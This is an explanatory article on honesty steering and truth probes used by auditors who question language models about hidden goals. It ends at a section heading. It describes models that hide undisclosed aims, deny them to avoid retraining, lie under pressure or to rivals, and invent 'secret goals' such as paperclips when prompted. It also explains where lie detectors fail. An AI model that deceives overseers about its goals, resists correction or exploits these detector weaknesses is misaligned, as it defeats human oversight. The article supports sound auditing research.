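# Honesty steering in interviews with language models about their own goals

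## What honesty steering is and why it is tried on questions about goals

Honesty steering alters the numbers inside a language model while it runs, to make the model more likely to say what it believes. Researchers first tried it on questions with known answers, such as where the world's highest mountain is. Auditors, who examine models for aims their developers did not intend, have since tried it on questions about what a model wants, what it plans and whether it is hiding something, which the model might have reason to dodge.

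Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), who set out the general method in *Representation Engineering*, told a model that its goal was to be a helpful AI assistant and asked what it planned to do next. The model gave a bland answer without steering, but talked of taking over the digital world when they applied a steering vector.

The researchers got this answer by subtracting a morality vector, not by adding an honesty vector. They had found a direction in the model's internal numbers that goes with moral behavior, and the figure labels its subtraction as "morality" with a minus sign. (Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*, an essay on the paper, describes the same example as adding "immorality" and "power-seeking".) Perhaps the model had the goal of taking over the world all along, and its moral training kept that goal out of its answers. Or perhaps a model pushed away from morality writes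 the lines of an immoral machine, and in the fiction it learned from, immoral machines take over the world. Astral Codex Ten raises the same doubt about whether turning up the power-seeking vector makes a model seek power or only mention it. The model's answer looks the same in both cases.

Using an honesty vector instead would not remove the difficulty. The sentence about the digital world would have looked much more like a confession, but the vector could still have produced it.

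### Activations and the steering formula

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers called the token's activation. Each layer updates the list from the layer below with information from earlier tokens. The model uses the top layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

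A model may give a clear answer even when another answer was almost as likely. Zou and colleagues had a model play a student who had earned a D- but could claim any grade because the teacher's gradebook was gone. The model admitted to the D-, but when it produced the letter, it gave D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%, with A and B at a little over 11% each. A small change to the activations could have made it lie.

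Steering supplies a push of this kind. At a chosen layer, the software replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, and α is the coefficient, which sets how strongly the vector applies. If h were (2, 0, 1), v were (1, −1, 0) and α were 0.5, then h' would be (2.5, −0.5, 1). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is no harder. The model carries on from h' as though it had computed those numbers itself. A negative α pushes the other way, as with morality in the example about plans. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were, so switching off the addition brings the original model back.

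For honesty, v is roughly the difference between a model's activations when it is asked to answer a question truthfully and when it is asked to answer the same question with a lie (Center for AI Safety, *Representation Engineering*, a short guide to the paper). Whoever applies the vector must also choose a layer and a coefficient. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) got the largest gains in honesty around layer 26 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. When they used the same formula to make the model more compassionate, high coefficients beyond layer 30 badly damaged the coherence of its text.

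The vector v is fixed, so it shifts the activations in the same direction whatever the question. Zou and colleagues list this as a drawback. For interviews about goals, it also means that a vector built from truths and lies about ordinary facts contains no information about what this particular model wants. So if a steered model names a particular aim, the details come from something the model learned about itself, from stories in its training data, or from the wording of the question.

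### True, honest and candid-sounding

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it believes, whether or not the belief is correct. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest when it answers "Sydney", even though the answer is false. If the same model is told to mislead the user and answers "Canberra", it has given a true answer dishonestly.

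Accuracy and honesty also differ in practice. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested a range of models and found that the larger ones were more accurate but no more honest. Most of the leading models of the time scored well on tests of truthfulness but still lied readily under pressure. An auditor can therefore infer little from a model's accuracy about whether it will admit to something.

To call an answer dishonest, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the model believes. In later work, Anthropic borrowed scenarios from that benchmark and first asked the question in a neutral setting, where the model had no incentive to distort its answer. The researchers then applied pressure and checked whether the model contradicted its first answer. "Belief" here means roughly what the model asserts when nothing in the situation gives it a reason to assert something else, and doesn't imply that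 the model has an inner life.

A statement can also sound frank while being neither true nor honest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, then planned how to keep the user from noticing. This reads like a private admission, but the machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training would have rewarded that goal. They describe a language model as something like an author, and the assistant that users talk to as one of its characters. On this account, when the model is given a sentence in which the character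 has a secret, it makes up a secret that fits.

A goal that changes from one run of a prompt to the next is unlikely to be one the model actually has. *What secret goals does Claude think it has* reports 100 completions of the same prompt from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. Paperclips came up in 13% of Opus 4's answers and 18% of Opus 4.5's. Other answers included summoning the Elder Gods, becoming a human being, and turning things into cheese. Opus 4.5 took back what it had written 58% of the time, compared with 4% for Opus 4.

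In that case, a leading half-sentence was enough to produce an unfounded confession, without a steering vector. A vector that makes a model speak in a confessional way might do the same.

### Why auditors want a truth serum

Most tests of honesty work because somebody already knows the answer, as with a question about which mountain is highest. Herbster and colleagues invented a specific mistake for the model in each test scenario, such as missing a security hole in a code review. They told the model in its instructions that it had made this mistake in an earlier session, then had the affected user ask about it. Because they know exactly what an honest reply has to disclose, they can count an omission as dishonesty.

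It is harder to check what a model says about its own aims. If training has left a model with an aim that its developers would not accept, there is no written record of that aim to compare its answers with. A model that can foresee that an admission would lead to retraining has a reason to deny the aim, and a model with no such aim would sincerely give the same denial, so the interviewer cannot tell the two apart by the answer alone. It is also hard to establish what the model believes in a neutral setting first, because any question about hidden aims may put pressure on a model that has one. The November 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, concludes that if models can reliably deceive evaluators about their goals, safety assessments based on questioning them or watching their behavior become unreliable.

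This is the background to a proposal that Anthropic published the same month in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*. The post begins with a hypothetical "truth serum for AIs", a technique that would reliably make a model truthful to the best of its own knowledge. A developer could release the honest version. If the technique made the model unfit for ordinary work, the developer could instead keep the honest version in-house and use it to audit the original before release. More speculatively, the honest version could help to oversee the original during training. Honesty steering is one candidate for such a technique, alongside prompting and further training.

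The words "to the best of its own knowledge" matter in that definition because even a perfect serum would only make a model honest, and its answers could still be wrong. A model that did not know it had a bad aim would still honestly deny having one. The name is also awkward, because the barbiturates that police and psychiatrists once used as truth serums made people talkative and suggestible, and what they said under the drug was unreliable.

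Steering requires access to a model's internals, because the software has to overwrite activations in the middle of a computation. Herbster and colleagues had this access because the weights of the Llama and Qwen models they used can be downloaded. An outside auditor who can only send messages to a company's closed model cannot steer it, so the method is limited to the developer and anyone the developer gives access to the internals.

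Some methods need no such access. Astral Codex Ten describes one in which the interviewer follows a suspected lie with odd, unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the pattern of replies to detect whether the model lied. This can flag a lie, but it does not produce the honest answer. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that methods confined to a model's outward behavior have structural limits, and that methods using its internal representations are more promising. The argument is strong for a model that has learned to give acceptable answers, but it shows only that the internals are worth examining, not that a particular vector makes the model answer truthfully.

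### Three readings of a steered answer

An auditor might ask a model whether it has an aim it has not disclosed, and the model might say no. If the auditor then adds an honesty vector and asks again, the model might reply that it tries to keep users talking for longer than they need. There are at least three possible explanations for the changed answer.

A steered answer may report a belief the model already held. If so, the model had some internal record of the disposition it describes, something in its training led it to withhold that record, and the steering vector weakened the withholding. This is the intended result of the truth-serum proposal, which assumes that the model has a belief to report. *Did you lie*, a study of lie detectors, shows how easily that assumption can fail. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may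 have come to believe the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a reflex, with no belief either way. If the steered answer does report a belief, it should stay much the same across rewordings and repeated runs, and it should vary with what the model was trained to do.

Or the model may be performing candor. The vector came from contrasts between honest and dishonest speech, and honest speakers in text characteristically admit things. Steering in that direction may make the model play a character who is confessing, and so invent something to confess. The paperclip answers show a similar performance brought on by a prompt. A performed aim may still be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten points out that when a model controls other systems through the text it writes, it may be reasonable to treat a vector for power-seeking talk as a vector for power-seeking. But a performed aim doesn't help an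 auditor learn what the model was like before it was steered.

The last possibility is that the model is agreeing with the questioner. Asking about an undisclosed aim suggests that there may be one, and the half-sentence about a secret goal shows that a model can take up such a suggestion without steering. A vector could unintentionally strengthen this tendency. When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 0 to 100%. An honesty vector might likewise make a model somewhat more willing to go along with whatever the questioner proposes.

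More than one of these explanations can apply to a single reply. The idea of a hidden aim may come from the question, the confessional tone from the vector, and the detail about keeping users talking from a real disposition. An auditor can begin to separate them by asking a model that does not have the aim the same question, with the same vector and coefficient. If that model also confesses, the first model's confession is weak evidence that it has the aim.

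## How honesty and truthfulness directions are built and added

The quality of the vector in such a test depends on the examples used to build it. Researchers run a model on two sets of texts that differ in honesty or in truth, record its activations, and look for a direction that leads from one set to the other. The direction will also include any other difference between the sets. If the honest examples were about cooking and the dishonest ones about banking, adding the vector might also make the model talk about food. For this reason, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), who surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, prefer matched pairs, in which the two texts differ only in the property of interest.

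Researchers build an honesty direction by contrasting honest and dishonest prompts or responses, and a truthfulness direction by contrasting true and false statements or answers. They use the two names loosely, so checking what they contrasted is safer than relying on the name.

### The same statement under two instructions

Zou and colleagues start with true statements about the world. They put each statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and then after the same instruction with "a dishonest person" in it. In both cases, they cut the statement off after each token in turn and record the activation at that point. After "The highest mountain in the world is", a model playing an honest person is presumably about to name Everest, while a model playing a dishonest one may be about to name something else.

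Subtracting the dishonest activation from the honest one removes most of what the two runs have in common, such as the topic of mountains. The researchers scale each difference to the same length and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. They use this direction, called the first principal component, as the honesty direction.

Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average, which can remove the honesty direction from the data. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3), where the first entry is the shift from dishonest to honest and the second is noise. Their average is (2, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.3) and (0, −0.3), so the method would return the noise. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The differences are then (2, 0.3) and (−2, 0.3), their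 average is (0, 0.3), and subtracting it leaves (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which vary along the first entry. The analysis finds a line but doesn't show which end of it is honest, so the researchers use labeled examples to set the sign.

Wehner and colleagues point out that, even with this precaution, the direction of greatest variation may not be the shift from dishonest to honest. If the pairs differ from one another more than the honest texts differ from the dishonest ones, the direction will mainly reflect that noise.

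The resulting vector could be used to classify new examples as carrying the honest or the dishonest instruction with over 90% accuracy. Because this only tested detection of the instruction, it does not show that the vector can distinguish true statements from false ones.

In some experiments, the same researchers instead built the contrast by adding either "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer" to ordinary requests from a public dataset. They also tried computing a new difference for each question, by running the question under both instructions and adding the difference between the two runs. This contrast vector raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat model from 31.0% to 47.9% on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A fixed vector reached only 34.1%, but the contrast vector needed more than three times the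 computation.

In an interview about goals, a contrast vector would have the advantage of coming from the model's processing of the question being asked. It could therefore carry information about that model's own goals, which a vector built from examples about geography cannot. But the contrast vector could equally carry whatever the wording of the question suggests.

### True and false answers, one attention head at a time

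In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) contrasted true answers to TruthfulQA questions with false ones, using the benchmark's labels. They did not instruct the model to be honest or dishonest.

The researchers also worked with individual attention heads rather than whole layers. Attention heads are components within each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens and add it to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them. For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. They then intervened only on the K heads with the most accurate probes.

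The steered layer computes

x' = x + Σ_h Q_h ( Att_h(P_h x) + α σ_h θ_h )

Here x is the activation that enters the layer. For each head h, P_h reduces x to the head's smaller space, Att_h brings in information from other tokens, and Q_h converts the result back to full size. The intervention adds only the last term to the ordinary model's computation. In that term, θ_h is the truthful direction for the head, σ_h is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the coefficient. For heads outside the best K, θ_h is zero. Scaling by σ_h gives a larger push to heads whose activations normally vary more along θ_h. With α = 15 and σ_h = 0.2, for instance, the head's output moves by 3 along θ_h.

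Because Q_h is linear, the layer in effect adds one fixed vector, α Σ_h σ_h Q_h θ_h, to the activation. So this is the earlier steering formula, with the vector limited to what a few chosen heads can produce.

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15, which left more than 95% of LLaMA-7B's heads unchanged. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model that answered "I have no comment" to every question would be truthful but uninformative. Stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful.

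The result is now mainly of historical interest. It showed in 2023 that a small fixed shift could double a truthfulness score, and much later work on steering builds on it. But the score counts true answers whether or not the model believed them, so it doesn't measure how often steering made the model state a belief it had been withholding.

### The average difference between honest and dishonest answers

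A simpler recipe takes pairs of responses, one honest and one dishonest, and averages the differences between their activations:

v = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

where a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the activations for the honest and dishonest member of pair i. The result is the same as subtracting the average dishonest activation from the average honest one. Early experiments used a single pair. Larger sets give better vectors, according to Wehner and colleagues, because accidents of wording tend to cancel out.

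Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used vectors of this kind in *AuditBench*, a collection of models trained to hide particular behaviors. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 40 of Llama 3.3 70B. The last token is a common choice because the model has processed the whole text by that point.

Sheshadri and colleagues also built a vector using prefilling, in which an auditor with enough access writes the opening words of a model's reply and lets the model continue. They compared activations after openings designed to draw out a confession with activations after ordinary openings. The resulting direction points toward confessing, whether or not the model has anything to confess.

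In pairs of responses, unlike pairs of instructions, the honest and dishonest texts use different words. If the honest responses are longer or more apologetic, the averaged vector will also reflect length and apology. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the model a question with two lettered answers and recording the activation at the letter it picks. They then have to shuffle which letter marks the honest answer, or the vector may capture the difference between A and B.

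### A classifier trained on the model's own answers

Herbster and colleagues have the model write both the truthful and the deflecting response. Each of their 50 training scenarios about an invented mistake has two prompts, identical except for a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The activations therefore come from answers the model produces when it complies with such an instruction, rather than from lies written for it.

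They average the activations over all the tokens of each answer to get a vector a, then fit a logistic regression. This classifier finds weights w and a bias b such that w·a + b is, as far as possible, positive for honest answers and negative for dishonest ones. Dividing w by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The projection u·h measures how far an activation h lies along u. The classification changes from dishonest to honest where the projection crosses the threshold m = −b/‖w‖.

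Lastly, they multiply u by the distance between the average honest and average dishonest projections, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by that distance.

### Why a good classifier may steer badly

The best direction for separating two sets with a classifier can be a poor steering vector for moving the model from one set to the other, and vice versa.

Suppose honest activations average (3, 1) and dishonest ones (1, 1), so the shift between them is (2, 0). Suppose also that some irrelevant feature of the text, such as its length, raises or lowers both entries together by a large random amount. The first entry alone then predicts honesty poorly, but subtracting the second entry from it cancels the random part and always leaves 2 for honest texts and 0 for dishonest ones. A classifier will therefore learn the direction (1, −1). Adding this direction as a steering vector would lower the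 second entry, even though its average is the same for honest and dishonest texts.

Li and colleagues found that shifting attention-head activations from the average for false answers toward the average for true ones worked better than shifting them along the probe's weights. Zou and colleagues compared several methods of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a described situation is. Logistic regression detected the concept most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. The difference between the two groups' average activations worked best overall.

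Herbster and colleagues steered successfully with logistic regression, but on Llama their direction was nearly the same as the mean difference. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.94 across layers. It was 0.80 on Qwen3.6-27B, where honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. The Llama results are therefore weak evidence about whether classifier weights are the better choice when the two directions differ substantially.

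Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, objects to averages and principal components because they find directions that separate the examples, rather than the directions that change behavior, which control requires. Clark runs the model on prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest" and stops before it answers, when about 95% of the activation is the same for both. Gradient descent then trains a small add-on to the model so that the settings +1 and −1 push activations in opposite ways along the remaining difference, with penalties to keep the text coherent.

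On the small model Gemma-3-1B, this add-on worked where arithmetic vectors failed entirely. Results on larger models varied considerably between training runs. The test used moral dilemmas in which honesty competes with other values. A model can condemn white lies and still misreport what it wants, so Clark's comparison does not show which method would work better for an auditor.

### Choosing a layer and a coefficient

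Researchers usually find the layer to steer by trial and error. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of their Llama model with a range of coefficients, and kept the setting that gave the highest honesty score while the text stayed at least 90% as coherent as normal. The best layer was 26, although honest and dishonest activations were furthest apart around layer 32, another sign that the best layer for reading honesty is not necessarily the best for steering it. Sheshadri and colleagues steered at layer 40 in models they had trained from the same Llama. In Qwen3.6-27B, the best layer was about halfway up.

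This kind of search requires answers that can be scored. An auditor asking about an unknown goal can't score the answers, so they have to reuse settings chosen on questions with known answers. Choosing the setting that produces the most striking confession would be a bad substitute for scoring.

The vector can also be added at more than one layer. Zou and colleagues added their contrast vectors at every third layer from 8 to 29 in the 7-billion-parameter model, with a coefficient of 0.25. A change at one layer affects every layer above it, so they recomputed each layer's vector after changing the layers below.

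Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over the whole stack, with most of it near the middle. They compute a separate direction for each layer, from last-token differences and principal component analysis, and give layer ℓ the strength

α_ℓ = exp( −(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ² )

This is a bell curve with its peak at layer μ. Its width σ is unrelated to the standard deviations σ_h above. In a model with 32 layers, μ = 16 and σ = 4 would give layer 16 a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 about 0.61, layers 8 and 24 about 0.14, and layer 4 about 0.01. The idea is to steer mostly where abstract features are easiest to tell apart, without relying on one layer.

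To check whether the bell curve's shape mattered, Góral and colleagues held the total strength fixed and instead distributed it at random, evenly over all layers, or evenly over a band around the best single layer. The bell curve produced the most honest answers in both models they compared this way. The comparison with the band isn't quite clean, because the two could differ in position as well as shape. They centered the band on the best single layer, which was layer 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, but searched separately for the center of the bell curve.

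Their description of the method also doesn't mention reversing signs before the principal component analysis. If their software subtracts the average, as most does, this may have removed part of the shift the analysis was meant to find.

Coefficients from different papers are in different units, so a larger one doesn't mean a stronger push. Li and colleagues use 15, measured in standard deviations of an attention head's output. Herbster and colleagues use 4, measured in distances between the honest and dishonest averages. Zou and colleagues use 0.25, which is a fraction of a freshly computed difference.

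### Steering the question or only the answer

The software can add the vector to every token, including those in the prompt, or only to the tokens the model generates. Herbster and colleagues tested both on a model instructed to deflect, which scored 24 out of 100 for honesty without steering. Adding the vector to the answer alone raised the score to 38, and adding it to the prompt as well raised it to 75. For their two other methods, described below, including the prompt raised the score from 42 to 77 and from 42 to 62.

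Much of the effect thus depends on changing how the model processes the prompt. All-token steering alters the activations at the prompt tokens, and the model's attention heads use those activations when it writes an answer. In these scenarios, the prompt contains the instruction to deflect, so the vector may work partly by weakening that instruction's influence.

A model trained to hide a behavior does so because of its weights, without an instruction in its prompt, so a vector that mostly weakens instructions might have less effect on it. Steering all tokens also changes the activations for the auditor's question, which makes it harder to say that the model answered the question as asked. Sheshadri and colleagues also steered all tokens.

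### Moving every token or only those below a threshold

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whether or not the model was about to lie. According to Wehner and colleagues' survey, mean-difference vectors work well for moving dishonest activations toward honest ones, but can greatly reduce performance when applied to activations that are already honest.

Herbster and colleagues therefore propose two methods that check each token first. Like ordinary steering, these methods move activations along u, but they also use the classifier's threshold m to decide which tokens to move. Let ρ = u·h be the token's projection and d the distance between the average honest and dishonest projections. Uniform steering computes

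h' = h + α d u

for every token. Target steering computes

h' = h + (s − ρ) u  if ρ < m, and h' = h otherwise

where s is a fixed target, equal to the average honest projection plus α standard deviations of the honest projections. Every token below the threshold ends up at s, however far below it began. Mirror steering computes

h' = h + 2α (m − ρ) u  if ρ < m, and h' = h otherwise

With α = 1, this reflects the token across the threshold, so a token below the threshold ends up the same distance above it.

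A two-dimensional example shows the difference. It uses the earlier averages, (3, 1) for honest activations and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, but without the shared noise. Then u = (1, 0), d = 2, and the projection is the first entry. The threshold is m = 2, halfway between the projected averages. One token is at (1.5, 4), on the dishonest side, and another is at (2.5, 4), on the honest side.

| Method | Token at (1.5, 4) | Token at (2.5, 4) |
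|---|---|---|
| Uniform, α = 1 | (3.5, 4) | (4.5, 4) |
| Target, α = 0, so s = 3 | (3, 4) | (2.5, 4) |
| Mirror, α = 1 | (2.5, 4) | (2.5, 4) |

Uniform steering moves both tokens by 2 and pushes the one that was already honest well past the honest average. The other methods don't change that token. The second entry, which could stand for the subject of the sentence, stays at 4 throughout because u has no component along it.

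Target and mirror steering differ most for a token just below the threshold. Target steering moves a token at (1.9, 4) to (3, 4), while mirror steering moves it only to (2.1, 4). This mattered on Llama, where tokens from ordinary tasks unrelated to lying also fell near or below the honesty threshold. Target steering moved these tokens a long way and damaged the model's general abilities, while mirror steering did much less harm.

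The coefficients in the table are small compared with those that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty on Llama. They used α = 4 for uniform steering, which would move the first token in the example to (9.5, 4), and α = 4 for mirror steering, which would move it to (5.5, 4). For target steering they used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. These are standard deviations of averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens, so the distance is shorter than 36 standard deviations of single tokens would be. Even so, the model generates text from activations well beyond those of its typical honest answers. For target and mirror steering, the chosen values were the highest they tried, so the best values may be higher.

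In interviews about goals, a method that steers only past a threshold may miss some false denials. The classifier learned what the model's activations look like when the model follows an instruction to deflect. If a model denies a hidden aim by reflex, or sincerely believes the denial, its activations may fall on the honest side of the threshold, and the method will not change them. An unchanged denial would then show only that the denial did not look like the lies in the training scenarios.

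### Truth labels and honesty instructions

Li and colleagues fitted their directions to labels for whether an answer is true. Zou and colleagues, and Herbster and colleagues, fitted theirs to instructions to be honest or dishonest. These approaches can give different directions because a sincere but mistaken answer, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, is labeled honest when the labels come from instructions but false when they come from the facts. If a model's beliefs are mostly right, the two sets of labels will mostly agree and the directions may be close, but none of the methods guarantees that they will be.

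The instruction-based recipes also differ from each other. In Zou and colleagues' pairs, the statement is true under both instructions, so the difference in activations can come from the role the model is told to play but not from the statement's truth. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios, the model has always made a mistake, so every honest answer admits it and the dishonest ones deny or evade it. A direction that represented only a readiness to admit fault would separate these answers as well as an honesty direction would. Adding scenarios in which the model has done nothing wrong, and the honest answer is a denial, could distinguish the two.

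## Whether the direction tracks truth, honesty or a candid role

A direction built from "be honest" and "lie" prompts could encode whether the model judges a statement to be true, whether what it asserts matches what it believes, or whether it is playing a frank or a deceitful speaker. In an interview about goals, steering toward a frank speaker might change the model's manner without bringing its answers closer to its beliefs.

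### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses make the same predictions for most statements. When an honest person says that Everest is the highest mountain, for example, the statement is true, the speaker believes it, and the speaker is being frank. Distinguishing the hypotheses requires statements that have some of these properties but not others.

Sincere errors, such as a model believing that Sydney is Australia's capital, are less useful than they seem for testing whether a direction in the model's activations tracks truth or honesty. A direction can only reflect what the model has computed, so if nothing in the model represents the mistake, even a truth direction will classify "Sydney" as true. These errors can distinguish truth from honesty only if the model has some doubt about its answer.

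True but misleading answers can help show whether the direction tracks truth or a candid role. Suppose a customer asks whether a phone has any defects, and a seller who knows that the battery fails replies that the screen passed every test. The seller believes this statement and it is true, but the reply is evasive. A committed flat-earther is the reverse case, a character who speaks candidly but says something false. When a model plays this character, whether the statement counts as honest depends on whether it is compared with the character's beliefs or the model's own.

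Someone who tells a white lie knows it is false, but a person who praises a friend's ugly scarf may have little in common with the deceitful character in the prompts. Fiction is the hardest case to predict. A storyteller asserts nothing, so the story is neither honest nor dishonest, but a model may still represent making things up as similar to lying.

The table shows where each hypothesis would place these cases, with "high" meaning the honest or true end of the direction.

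| Case | Truth | Honesty | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | High, unless the model has doubts | High | High |
| White lie | Low | Low | Somewhat low |
| True but misleading answer | High | High | Low |
| Frank character with false beliefs | Low | Low by the model's beliefs, high by the character's | High |
| Fiction | High if the story sets the standard, low if the world does | No clear prediction | Depends on how close storytelling is to lying |

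### What the accuracy above 90% shows

Zou and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90% for detecting the instruction. This result is compatible with all three hypotheses, and also with a fourth, that the direction tracks obedience.

Every statement in the pairs was true, so each one complied with the instruction to be honest and violated the instruction to be dishonest. A direction for obedience would therefore separate the honest examples from the dishonest ones perfectly.

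Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this problem perfect aliasing. It occurs when two labels agree on every example used to fit a probe, so the examples cannot show which label the probe has learned. Jayabahu studied it in a game where the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. If the secret is 1, the truth and the prescribed answer are both 1 with an ally, but with a rival the prescribed answer is 0.

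Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted one truth probe on ally conversations only and another on both ally and rival conversations. Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gets 0. On rival conversations, the ally-only probe averaged 0.006 and the mixed probe averaged 1.000. The prescribed answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the ally-only probe would score 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

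The mixed probe shows that information about the truth was still in the model after it learned to lie, so the 0.006 does not mean that this information was lost. However, the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the secret value, it may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt. The game shows that the naming problem is real, but provides little evidence about beliefs that a model has to work out for itself.

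von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly for obedience. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". A truth direction should favor 13. Zou and colleagues' direction scored 0.069, so it nearly always placed the wrong but obedient answer closer to the honest end.

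Aliasing in the training pairs can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on plain true and false statements, with no instructions, did just as badly, scoring 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that training models to be honest links dishonesty with breaking instructions in general. Whatever the cause, an auditor who adds such a direction may make the model more compliant as well as more honest.

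Obedience doesn't explain every honesty direction. In Herbster and colleagues' training scenarios, the truthful and the deflecting responses both do what their prompts ask, so they don't differ in obedience. Adding the resulting vector also made the model disobey an instruction to deflect, which a vector for obedience should not do.

### Directions for truth in plain statements

Most of the evidence that models represent truth comes from simple sentences labeled true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that sufficiently large models represent the truth of such sentences linearly, so a single direction separates the true ones from the false ones. Probes trained on simple facts also work when two facts are joined by "and" or "or", although *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they work better with "and".

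Zou and colleagues used a truthfulness direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat got 29.9% right when they chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, and between 65.9% and 69.8% when they chose the answer that scored highest on the truthfulness direction. They conclude that the model often knowingly departs from what it believes. But prompting the same model to rate how truthful each answer was got 59.2%, so most of this knowledge can be elicited without the direction. The 29.9% score may largely reflect how often people write the misconceptions down, which makes them probable continuations.

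*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would keep track of truth. In the paper's data, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that registers whether the text so far is true can predict the rest better. A one-layer toy model trained on such data first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line.

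If large models learn truth in this way, the truth and role hypotheses are less distinct than they appear. A model can predict a text better if it can tell whether that kind of text, or that kind of author, tends to be right. A truth direction might then have begun as a measure of the source's reliability.

A direction found with one kind of statement may also fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the Ring. On Llama 3.3 70B, however, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. So these probes seem to track whether a claim about a novel is true within the novel.

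The same probes mostly failed on sycophantic answers, where the model dropped its original answer to match a user who claimed expertise. Their AUROC was about 0.55, close to guessing. Ying and colleagues count these changed answers as lies, but the supposed expert might sometimes have persuaded the model, in which case the new answer would match its belief.

In their other difficult test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, an instruction much like the one in Zou and colleagues' pairs. They labeled true statements as lies here because the user expects falsehoods. With these reversed labels, a probe that tracked only truth should score near 0, and one that tracked only what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on the reversed labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements,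 so it still partly tracked truth, but in reverse.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so this model has a general truth direction. However, a contrast drawn from only one kind of example may not find it.

A general truth direction may not be good for steering. Ying and colleagues added several directions to Llama-8B while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small and come from one model, but they suggest that a model can encode a general notion of truth without using it to generate its answers.

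Interviews add a further complication because they run over several turns. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed true and false statements in short conversations and trained probes on the last token. In two 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the lie. Ending every conversation with a request to consider whether it contained lies greatly improved transfer. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from giving every conversation the same ending.

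An auditor who reads a truth direction at the end of an interview may therefore learn about the last remark but miss a false denial three turns earlier. The wording of a closing question about lying seems to matter less. *Did you lie* compared probes that read the model's activations as it answered whether it had lied, whether it had been honest, or whether its answer had been truthful. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, was 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. The probes evidently use much the same information whichever question is asked, so this method cannot distinguish a truth signal from an honesty signal.

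### Fiction and other false alarms

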